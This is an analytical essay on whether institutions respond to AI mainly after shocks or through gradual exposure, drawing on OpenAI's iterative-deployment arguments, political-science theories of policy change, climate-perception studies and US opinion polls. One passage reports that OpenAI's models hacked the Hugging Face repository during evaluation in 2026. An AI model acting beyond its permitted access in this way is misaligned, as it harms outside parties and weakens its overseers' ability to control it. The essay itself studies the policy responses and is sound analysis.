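# What makes institutions respond to AI: sudden shocks or gradual exposure

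## The claim that gradual releases give society time to adapt

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems to the public in small steps so that society can adjust to each one. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has defended the practice for years, and much of its defence concerns institutions such as governments, schools and employers. It argues that these institutions would have to improvise if powerful AI arrived all at once, but that gradual releases let them learn what it does, notice where it causes trouble and write rules while mistakes still do little harm. Evidence from the period since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 can help show whether institutions have adapted this way or have mostly responded to a few startling events.

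### The case for iterative deployment

The fullest early statement of this claim is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after the company launched ChatGPT. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to deploy more and more powerful systems and gain experience with them in the real world, because a gradual transition to AGI "is better than a sudden one". It said a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and downsides themselves, adapt the economy and "put regulation in place". It would also let society work out what it wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

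The same document gives a separate reason for gradual releases, which is that they help the company itself learn. OpenAI wanted a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" so that it would not have only one chance to get things right. It can find out how people misuse a model and fix the next one even if no parliament passes a law. Evidence about laws and school rules therefore bears on the claim that society adapts, but not on the claim that the developer learns.

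In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. That made it sensible to treat each current system with more caution than its power seemed to warrant, and OpenAI says this is why it at first held back GPT-2, its 2019 language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

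Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this history. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reported that he praised most of the post but said it rewrote the story of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". He considered the cautious, staged release of GPT-2 to be iterative deployment already. The phrase can therefore describe both a model released in stages over several months and a free chatbot open to anyone from its first day. A developer can call its releases iterative even when some of them startle the public.

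In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had shown the public GPT-1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of building in secret until GPT-5 because the world needs time to adapt. "AI and surprise don't go together," he said, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He counted this approach among the best things OpenAI had done because it got people to take AGI seriously and think about governance "before we're under the gun". Fridman replied that progress still felt like a series of leaps from outside. Altman said it felt "pretty continuous" to him, but that the goal was "not to have shock updates to the world". If people felt them anyway, he said, OpenAI was "somehow missing the mark" and should perhaps release in even smaller steps.

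That exchange shows that the same releases can seem gradual to some people and sudden to others. Staff at a laboratory watch a model improve week by week, while a legislator sees a named product, then nothing for months, then another. The legislator's view is the one that matters for a claim about institutions. Altman also wanted releases to hold the world's attention without surprising anyone, and he credited his strategy with both effects. These effects may conflict, and he did not explain what would keep legislators attentive once nothing surprised them.

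OpenAI has never said that gradual release would be enough under all conditions. In 2023 it expected that even a transition that began slowly would go "pretty quickly in the final stages", and it said it might change its plans if the dangers of deployment outweighed the benefits. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two possible futures. In one, AI spreads as earlier technologies did, society has a chance to adapt and the ordinary tools of policy should work. In the other, superintelligence develops at unprecedented speed, and typical regulation probably cannot do much. The claim about adaptation applies to the first. If institutions responded well between 2022 and 2026, that would be weak evidence about how they would cope with much larger steps.

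### How to test it

The wording closest to a prediction comes from Altman (2026), who wrote in *Our principles* that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it, and that this takes time. If institutions do deal with each level as it arrives, their actions should show a response to each one.

In a hypothetical example, developers make twenty notable releases over four years, and governments adopt forty laws and rules on AI in the same period. If institutions adapt gradually, those forty should be spread across the four years, with about two following each release after a delay for drafting. If institutions act only in response to shocks, most of the forty should come in the months after two or three events, with long gaps between.

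Real data will be harder to interpret because drafting times vary a great deal, so laws prompted by a single shock can pass over several years and look like steady growth. Legislatures also pass many bills at the end of a session, which creates clusters unrelated to AI. A steady flow of laws might come from campaigning by interest groups and have little to do with anyone's experience of the releases.

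Counting adopted measures also cannot settle OpenAI's claim that gradual release is better than sudden release, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had worked in secret until GPT-5. If the measures turn out to cluster in time, that would weaken the account of how society adapts, but secrecy might still have gone worse.

### Shocks and gradual exposure

A *shock* here means a datable event that sharply raises attention to AI, whether or not it causes harm or shows a new capability. Requiring either would exclude some of the clearest cases. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that the companies were not acting responsibly. Lichtenberg (2026),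 in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that Coxon was repeating what others had said before him, to far less notice.

*Gradual exposure* is growing familiarity with AI through many small releases, none of which stands out. In its 2025 post, OpenAI gave the example of the Turing test, which in its popular form asks whether a computer can pass for a human in conversation. People had treated passing it as a distant milestone for decades, and there is no agreed date when a computer first did so. OpenAI recalled that the milestone "went whooshing by" and that it seemed strange "how much daily life just kept going".

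That calm is consistent with two opposite explanations. People may have adapted to the change because it came gradually, as defenders of iterative deployment hoped, or they may never have seen it as something that required a decision. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires looking at what institutions did.

These are the main shocks since 2022:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
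- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **May 2023:** Leading researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its reasoning model R1.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that its models hacked the AI repository Hugging Face.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for a slowdown.

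Of these events, only ChatGPT and R1 were releases. The breach happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), and the other events were people speaking in public. A developer's release schedule therefore controls only some of the shocks, so smoother releases can neither protect society from all of them nor remove all those that could prompt institutions to respond.

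### Attention, proposals and adopted measures

*Institutional response* means what governments and organisations do about AI, and it is worth measuring at three levels.

Attention, which includes news coverage, hearings, speeches and public argument, is the easiest response to see. For *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected about 3.8 million tweets on ChatGPT that 1.6 million users in 117 countries posted between its launch and 1 February 2023. The conversation grew more critical over those two months, but this change needs careful interpretation, because they found that the early enthusiasts had mostly kept their views and that more sceptical people had joined later. Programmers and others in technical jobs tended to join first, and people who write for a living tended to join later, with more doubts.

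Proposals are bills, draft rules and formal plans that do not yet bind anyone. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. On 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

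Adopted measures are laws, rules, standards, budgets, new bodies or internal policies that have taken effect, whether or not they come from a government. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its AI training for two weeks and was introducing new security protocols. It was the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

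An observer who mixes these levels can reach almost any conclusion. Someone who counted bills at the end of July would have seen Congress respond to a shock within two days, with the Kill Switch Act. An equally accurate count of federal statutes would not have included the act, because it had still not become law four months later. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted it passed in the short session before the new Congress.

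The launch of ChatGPT had equally mixed results. The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared possible AI warning signs with past disasters, credits the launch with opening the way for open letters from thousands of researchers, amendments to the European Union's AI Act and new government AI safety institutes in several countries. It also notes that no binding international agreement followed, and that the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only non-binding declarations. How strong a stimulus the launch appears to have been therefore depends on which of these results an observer uses to measure it.

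The longer institutions take to respond, the harder it is to tell what they are responding to. A hearing two days after an event is good evidence that the event caused it, though poor evidence that anything will change. A law passed two years later is a definite change, but by then legislators have lived through many small releases and probably several more shocks, any of which may have moved them. Even a gap of months leaves room for doubt. In late July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the US Senate's judiciary committee testimony on AI regulation that *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still refers readers to. This was eight months after ChatGPT's release and two months after the extinction statement, and the date does not show which of them, if either, put AI on the committee's agenda.

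A short gap between a shock and a response can also mislead. OpenAI's pause became public four weeks after the breach, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Fortune, OpenAI had also judged that an unreleased model called Astra, which it said had played no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's existing internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing development at that threshold. The denial should not carry too much weight, since a company has reasons to present a pause as planned, and OpenAI did concede that the breach had underscored the urgency. Still, a rule written in a calmer period but triggered in an alarming one does not fit neatly under either gradual adaptation or reaction to a shock. Other measures may well have the same mixed origin, and their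 dates alone will not reveal it.

### The worry about smoothness

Altman's case for avoiding surprise is in some tension with a remark he made later in the same 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said people give more weight to risks that would "make a good climax scene of a movie" than to risks that do great harm on "a slow burn". Air pollution has killed far more people than nuclear reactors have, he said, yet most people would worry more about living beside a reactor than beside a coal plant. He expected AI to bring both kinds of harm.

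If he is right about people, and institutions resemble the people who run them, then a developer that eliminated shock updates would give legislators, school boards and regulators slightly more time to adapt with each release, but slightly less reason to do so. By September 2026 the pace of development was itself causing alarm. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei were both calling for a slowdown, and that Amodei argued more time would allow the public deliberation that society needs. Like the case for iterative deployment, his argument assumes that institutions will use the time they get. But they may act mainly when something startles them, and smoother releases would startle them less often.

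## What theories of policy change predict

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s over whether governments change policy in small steps or in bursts. The main theories come from research on budgets, disasters and public health, mostly in the United States, but each implies something about how institutions will respond to AI.

### Change in small steps

The oldest of these theories is incrementalism, which the political scientist Charles Lindblom set out in a 1959 essay on "muddling through". In this view, officials start from last year's policy and adjust it slightly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, list the reasons incrementalists gave. Small changes are easier to reverse if they turn out to be mistakes, and they let people form stable expectations. Institutions with overlapping powers also have to compromise, which cuts large proposals down.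 The point about mistakes resembles OpenAI's case for gradual releases, although Lindblom was describing steps taken by governments, not companies.

If incrementalism holds for AI, each release should lead to minor corrections, such as a revised school rule or an extra paragraph in an existing statute. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen defended a subtler version in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), arguing that gradual changes can add up to a transformation. They call it layering when people add new rules beside old ones, and conversion when people put old rules to new uses. In what they call drift, legislators leave a rule alone, but its effects change because the world around it does.

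A count of new AI laws would capture layering but miss conversion and drift. For example, a consumer-protection agency that applied an old ban on deceptive advertising to chatbots would be responding to AI without adopting anything new.

### Long stability and sudden bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed the best-known alternative, punctuated equilibrium, in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. In this pattern, policy barely changes for long periods and then changes in large bursts. They attributed the long periods of stability to policy monopolies, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as stable conditions that control both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Jones and Baumgartner's *The Politics of Attention* (2005) gives the example of American pesticide policy, where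 the specialists in charge cared about farm output and ignored environmental harm. When outsiders win attention for a different view of an issue, the monopoly can break down and policy can change fast.

AI does not fit this account very well. In late 2022 most legislatures had few AI policies for a monopoly to protect, so a burst of AI laws might only show that legislatures were starting to make laws in a new field.

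Jones and Baumgartner's later work rests on a more general mechanism that also applies to new fields. Officials receive far more information than they can use. They fixate on one or two indicators and neglect the rest until they can no longer ignore it, when ideally they would weigh all of it and adjust policy in proportion. Jones and Baumgartner's example is Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where American policymakers had plenty of information about problems but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse came out.

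Incrementalism and this mechanism lead to different predictions about the sizes of policy changes. If each year's change is the sum of many small influences, the sizes should follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, with many moderate changes and almost no huge ones. If officials underreact for years and then overreact, the distribution should have a tall central peak and "fat tails", meaning that most changes are tiny but more are enormous than a normal distribution would produce.

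Jones and Baumgartner compared these predictions with inflation-adjusted yearly percentage changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003, and found the tall peak and the fat tails. They cite other researchers who found similar shapes in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school district spending.

They also showed by simulation that uneven attention alone can fatten the tails. They measured this by kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when the tails are fatter. Combining five artificial indicators with equal weights produced a kurtosis of 2.94, and giving one indicator 80% of the weight raised it to 5.65.

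The high central peak means that incrementalism describes most years quite well. Jones and Baumgartner (2006) likewise wrote in *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* that "stasis, rather than crisis, typically characterizes most policy areas". But they concluded that incrementalism's supporters "got it right but told only half the story". For AI, they would expect little change in most years and a great deal in a few.

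### How steady pressure turns into bursts

Many laws may pass at about the same time without any one event causing them, because institutions with friction can produce bursts on their own. Friction here means whatever makes it hard to act, such as the need to win majorities, overcome vetoes and find time on a crowded agenda.

Jones and Baumgartner simulated an institution of this kind over a million periods, each with a signal drawn at random from a normal distribution. If the signal and any stored pressure together passed a threshold, the institution responded in full. Otherwise it responded only in part, and the rest of the pressure carried over to the next period. Signals in the opposite direction could cancel stored pressure, as when a problem subsides. In one run with a high threshold, the signals had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 and the responses had a kurtosis of 371, but the bursts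 disappeared when there was no friction.

Extreme signals were no more common in this simulation than in a normal distribution, so unusual shocks cannot explain the bursts. Jones and Baumgartner accept that an outside event can explain any particular large change, but they argue that outside events cannot explain the overall pattern of long stability and sudden change. If ten AI laws passed in the six months after a scandal, the scandal might explain their timing even if most of the pressure behind them had come from years of ordinary experience with AI. Bunched laws would therefore not be good evidence against gradual exposure, although evenly spaced laws would be evidence against the idea that institutions need shocks.

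The simulation's signals varied at random, so it does not show what a perfectly constant flow would do. Its results were also less extreme than the real budget data, and Jones and Baumgartner suspected that this was partly because it left out positive feedback, in which actors react to one another. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart looked for friction and imitation, a form of positive feedback, in Belgian parliamentary questions and media coverage from the 1990s, and found that each contributed to the bursts independently. Imitation could bunch AI laws too, for instance if one American state passed a bill and a dozen others copied it.

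In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found that friction in the United States, Belgium and Denmark increases as an issue moves further along the policy process. Adopted measures on AI should therefore come in sharper bursts than hearings or speeches. Friction would be the likelier cause if attention rose smoothly and only the laws came in bursts, whereas shocks would be likelier if attention itself jumped after particular events.

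Fat tails may be weaker evidence for punctuated equilibrium than they seem. *Punctuated Equilibrium or Incrementalism in Policymaking*, an article in *Research & Politics*, objects that the usual test assumes the inputs to policy vary by about the same amount in every period. It found that the variance of one input, answers to opinion surveys, changes over time. If researchers pool calm years with turbulent ones, even an institution that always responded in proportion could appear to act in bursts. This is a serious problem when studying responses to AI, because the technology changed much faster in some years than others.

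### What a single event can do

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises John Kingdon's explanation of when policy changes, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy*. Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream is the issues competing for attention, and the policy stream is the solutions people have already worked out. The politics stream covers who holds power, what interest groups want and how politicians read the national mood. When the streams join, a policy window opens briefly and advocates can push their measures through.

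For AI, this implies that a shock will produce laws only where someone has a usable proposal and politicians are willing to adopt it. Those laws may contain ideas much older than the shock. The AI Kill Switch Act paired a vivid problem with a written solution from the start, but Congress has not yet passed it.

Kingdon also allowed for gradual exposure. Officials may notice a problem because statistics are getting worse or an existing programme is failing. But he thought such signs usually need "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

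The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed this idea to measure it. In *After Disaster* (1997), he studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm must fall on a particular area or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at virtually the same time. He called these events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get.

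Many disasters lead to little mobilisation, and even intense attention may not change policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of American school shootings, which repeatedly reach the political agenda but seldom lead to policy change, partly because rival camps promote competing accounts of the problem.

New laws after a disaster don't prove that legislators learned from it either. Birkland's first book covered agendas, and his follow-up, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), covered policy change after catastrophes (Reiners, 2007, *Review of Lessons of Disaster*). In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland argued that official "lessons learned" reports seldom contain much real learning, because officials often write them in a hurry to "do something". DeLeo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the US Congress, which enacted eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020.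 These laws dealt with the pandemic's immediate effects and did not try to prevent another one. Iterative deployment needs legislators both to react to incidents and to handle the next model better, and a rush of AI laws after an incident would likewise show only that they had reacted.

Research on events also gives some support to the gradual view. DeLeo and colleagues cite findings that a single event tends not to open a policy window, but experience built up over several events can. They also argue that sudden events and worsening statistics are not sharply distinct, since case counts that climb within weeks can push a problem to the top of the agenda much as an earthquake does. A quick series of modest AI releases might therefore have the effect of a shock even if no single release stood out.

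Their example of avian influenza is closer to what OpenAI hopes for. Human cases accumulated slowly over several years, which gave policymakers a chance to prepare before a pandemic occurred. But public health has agencies that watch for such signs, and hardly any agencies did this for AI in 2022.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) applies the idea of focusing events to AI. The London research institute argues that governments will probably need a major disruption before they agree on binding international rules. Comparing the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, it also warns that a crisis may produce little. In its view, crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones, and COVID-19 led to almost no durable international system despite its enormous scale. Three chosen cases cannot show how often crises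 lead to reform, but they suggest that what a shock can achieve depends on work people did before it, when little seemed to be happening.

### How concern fades

The American economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how the public loses interest in a problem. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists his five stages. In the first, a problem exists but few people notice it. The second is "alarmed discovery", along with enthusiasm for solving the problem. In the third, people realise how much progress would cost, and in the fourth, their interest declines. In the fifth, the issue is quieter but still gets more attention than it did before its discovery.

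Peters and Hogwood tested this idea with 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982, including the creation, replacement and abolition of agencies. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity averaged 66% higher after it. Organisations remained after the alarm faded, with staff, budgets and clients who would defend them. A brief scare about AI could also have lasting effects if a government set up a new body before interest waned. Because the data are grouped by decade, they cannot show whether a single event or years of accumulating concern caused each peak.

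Some threats never get a proper stage of alarmed discovery. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call such a threat a creeping crisis. It develops slowly and gives off warning signs, but it gets uneven attention and the authorities do too little about it. They acknowledge that the main advantage of a slow threat is that it gives authorities time to act, which is the benefit Altman and Amodei hope a slower pace would bring. But Boin and colleagues argue that the extra time is useless if authorities do not realise they need to use it.

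Authorities may fail to respond to a gradually growing threat for several reasons. The signs are scattered, and people disagree about whether they have a common cause. Officials may also deal with one symptom so well that people stop paying attention while the underlying threat keeps growing. If a developer fixed a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, for example, the news coverage might stop before anyone had asked how to test the next model. People may also come to depend on what produces the threat, as they have with cheap antibiotics, and choose to accept the risk.

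In the Netherlands, experts had warned about organised crime for years, but politicians did not make it a priority. The day after the lawyer Derk Wiersum was murdered in September 2019, they called for a broad campaign against it. Boin and colleagues use this example to help define a concept, but they do not measure how often it occurs. Their cases are mostly threats that eventually became crises or clearly remain unsolved, so slow problems that officials handled quietly are largely missing.

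### A worked illustration

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the argument about shocks and gradual exposure partly depends on. Let *C* be an institution's level of concern about AI. Each month a fraction *k* of last month's concern carries over, and new events add to it:

*C* this month = *k* × *C* last month + new input

The institution starts with no concern and acts when *C* reaches 8. In one scenario, a single shock adds 12 in the first month and nothing follows. In the other, small releases add 1 every month, for the same total over a year.

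| Share carried over each month | One jump of 12 | Steady input of 1 a month |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.8 | Triggers action at once, but stays above 8 for only two monthly readings (12, 9.6, then 7.7) | Levels off at 5 and never triggers action |
| *k* = 0.95 | Triggers action at once and stays above 8 for eight monthly readings | Triggers action in month 10 |

Splitting the shock into twelve equal parts prevents a response when *k* is 0.8 but only delays it when *k* is 0.95. The dividing line is 0.875, at which concern halves in a little over five months if nothing new happens. The dispute is therefore partly about how fast institutions forget. It is also about how much concern each release adds, because an input of 2 a month would trigger action in month 8 even with *k* at 0.8.

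The model can also produce bursts without any shock. Suppose that concern, *C*, drops back to zero each time the institution acts. With *k* at 0.95 and a steady input of 1, the institution then acts in months 10, 20 and 30 and does nothing in between. Someone who saw only the dates of its laws might wrongly infer that a separate shock caused each one.

Shocks and gradual exposure can also work together. With *k* at 0.8, steady releases hold concern at 5, so an extra jump of 3 is enough to trigger action. Without those releases, it would take a jump of 8. A large shock keeps concern above the threshold for only two readings, so legislators would have little time to write a law unless they already had a draft, as Kingdon's account of policy windows suggests.

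### What theory cannot settle

None of these theories gives a value of *k* for AI. Downs's cycle suggests that the public forgets quickly, while Peters and Hogwood's results suggest that organisations with their own staff and budgets attend to a problem for much longer. So *k* may be low for voters, higher for a legislature and higher still for a specialised agency. In the model, every small release also adds the same amount of concern, but people might react less to the tenth release than to the first. Experiments on abrupt and gradual change can test that assumption more directly than theory can.

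It is also unclear whether a positive event, such as the launch of a popular product, counts as a focusing event. ChatGPT's launch was sudden and unusual, and legislators could try the chatbot as soon as everyone else. But Birkland's definition requires harm or a sign of future harm, and whether a useful chatbot qualified is debatable. Kingdon's wider definition fits more easily, since it includes powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2024) already treats generative AI as a focusing event within Kingdon's framework.

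Researchers disagree about whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it did not meet the classic definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one area and officials knew of it before the public did. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it "a prime example of a massive global focusing event". Birkland himself has had second thoughts about how clear focusing events are, questioning in a conference paper (Birkland, 2019) whether an event that happens at a definite place and time is any less ambiguous in its causes and solutions.

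How far findings about disasters apply to AI depends partly on how researchers classify ChatGPT. An oil spill creates victims and usually someone to blame, whereas a popular chatbot has millions of satisfied users and a company that wants to keep them. Politicians may therefore pay as much attention to the chatbot but feel much less pressure to restrict it.

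## Experiments and polls on sudden and slow change

The best controlled evidence on whether people notice sudden changes more than gradual ones comes from research on climate change. For AI, there are a few experiments with headlines and many opinion polls.

### Jumps and trends in the climate

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, describes experiments with 799 people. The researchers explained the basic design in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. Each participant saw one of two charts about a fictional town, showing either its winter temperatures over the years or whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both charts, then asked how much climate change had affected the town.

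People who saw the lake chart rated the effect 0.40 standard deviations larger than people who saw the temperature chart (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). A random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although their chart showed no temperatures. The results were similar when the researchers used real records.

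A follow-up with 398 people suggested a reason. Those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, and they agreed more about when it had happened. The researchers call the perceived shift an illusion because the underlying trend was gradual.

The experiments therefore compared two ways of presenting a slow change, not a slow change with a sudden one. This matters for iterative deployment because people may judge AI by whether it can do a particular thing, such as write a passable school essay. Steady improvement could then startle them when AI became able to do it, however small the steps between releases. The researchers have not tested whether people who perceive a larger impact do anything about it.

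Slow change can also escape notice through *baseline shift*, in which people come to see a once-startling condition as normal. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast this happens with weather. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county were about the weather each week. They then examined how this number depended on the week's temperature and the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years, using the 1981–1990 average as a reference.

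People tweeted more about the weather when cold weeks were unusually cold and when hot, humid weeks were unusually hot. But once a county had experienced the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, people there stopped remarking on it. They seemed to get used to unusual heat faster, although that estimate was less precise.

People might have stopped remarking on the weather because they had adapted to it, or only because it no longer surprised them. To find out which, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people were apparently no longer surprised by the weather but had not adapted to it. The public's calm after computers passed the Turing test could have either explanation. A similar test for AI would need a measure of harm that did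 not depend on people talking about AI.

The results also allowed Moore and colleagues to estimate what people treat as normal weather:

Normal temperature = *w*₂ × temperature 2 years ago + … + *w*₈ × temperature 8 years ago

The weights, *w*, add up to 1, and temperatures from two to four years ago count most. Suppose a town warms by 0.05 °C every year and the weights average out to a lag of four years. Each year will then seem only 0.2 °C warmer than normal, even after 60 years, when the town has warmed by 3 °C. If the same 3 °C came in a single jump, people would notice the full increase for two years, and then it would fade until it seemed normal after eight. In this model, people notice how fast the temperature is changing rather than how much it has changed in total. When Moore and colleagues applied the model to projections of severe warming in the 21st century, 26% of years still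 came out colder than people would expect.

They noted that their results cover only average temperatures, and that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

Both studies are about individuals and the climate, so applying them to AI is an inference, and applying them to institutions is a further one. AI has changed much faster than the climate, and in this model faster change is more noticeable. Institutions can also record a fixed baseline. Climate scientists often measure warming against the preindustrial period, however ordinary recent summers feel, and an agency that gave every new AI model the same tests could detect a trend that its staff no longer noticed. But legislatures depend more on public attention, and Moore and colleagues warned that if people quickly stop noticing unusual weather, there may be few opportunities to pass climate policy.

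### What warnings about extinction do to opinion

Experiments on AI have tested the effect of what a message says more than the effect of sudden news. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest, three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

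The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines made people worry less about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group, people thought those harms were more likely than an existential catastrophe.

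A handful of headlines can therefore shift opinion a little, at least for a few minutes. The experiments did not follow people over time, so they cannot show whether the change would last, or whether five headlines in one day would shift opinion more than one a month. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction "have not produced sustained mobilization", and that concern rises more when messages describe nearer harms such as unemployment.

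The extinction statement of May 2023 provided a rough test outside the laboratory. Days after its release, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) showed the statement to 2,407 US adults. The organisation estimated that 59% of the public agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

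People can agree with a statement they have just read without having changed their minds, so a question about daily worry is a better measure of its effect. The organisation had also asked this question of 2,444 adults on 14 April, in a poll published separately (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Between April and June, the share who did not worry about AI at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A random person in June would be more worried than a random person in April 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The statement seems to have had almost no immediate effect on everyday worry. However, the April poll came after the March letter calling for a pause, so it was not taken during a quiet period.

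Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that many who rejected the statement said other threats were more imminent. Some thought AI might become a threat later but was not one yet.

### Did concern jump, fade or climb?

Polls that repeat a question over several years can show more about lasting change. The most useful is from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Every year since 2021 it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the percentage of US adults who were more concerned than excited. It combines the survey dates from Pew Research Center (2026) with the results by age from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

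| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The December 2022 survey began twelve days after ChatGPT's launch, when concern among adults as a whole had hardly changed from the year before, although the 2021 question was worded slightly differently. By the following August, concern had risen by 14 points. It then stayed within two points of that level for three years, while developers released many more systems.

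The timing of the jump is uncertain because Pew did not ask the question between December and August. Concern could have risen suddenly after one event, or by about two points a month as people tried chatbots and read about them. ChatGPT's launch, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came before the August survey. The results suggest that the launch did not immediately alarm people.

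The flat total after 2023 also hides different trends by age. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern jumped to 59% and then fell to 47%. Among those 65 and over, it jumped and stayed high, and among those under 30, it rose by another 13 points. Margins of error are wider for age groups than for the whole sample, but changes of 12 or 13 points are probably too large to be noise. Depending on the age group chosen, the data could support any of the three accounts of public opinion.

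A plateau in concern does not prove that people remember a shock for years, because they may forget quickly while new releases keep renewing their concern. Pew's question can also miss growing concern, since a person who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now frightened would give the same answer both times.

More specific questions do show recent increases. Pew found that the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. On a similar question, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a rise from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) reported 79%, up from 73% a year earlier and 75% before that. Pew and Quinnipiac took their latest readings before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so this shock cannot explain the increases they found. This is some of the better polling evidence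 for gradual exposure, although two readings are too few to tell whether opinion rose steadily between them.

### High concern and low priority

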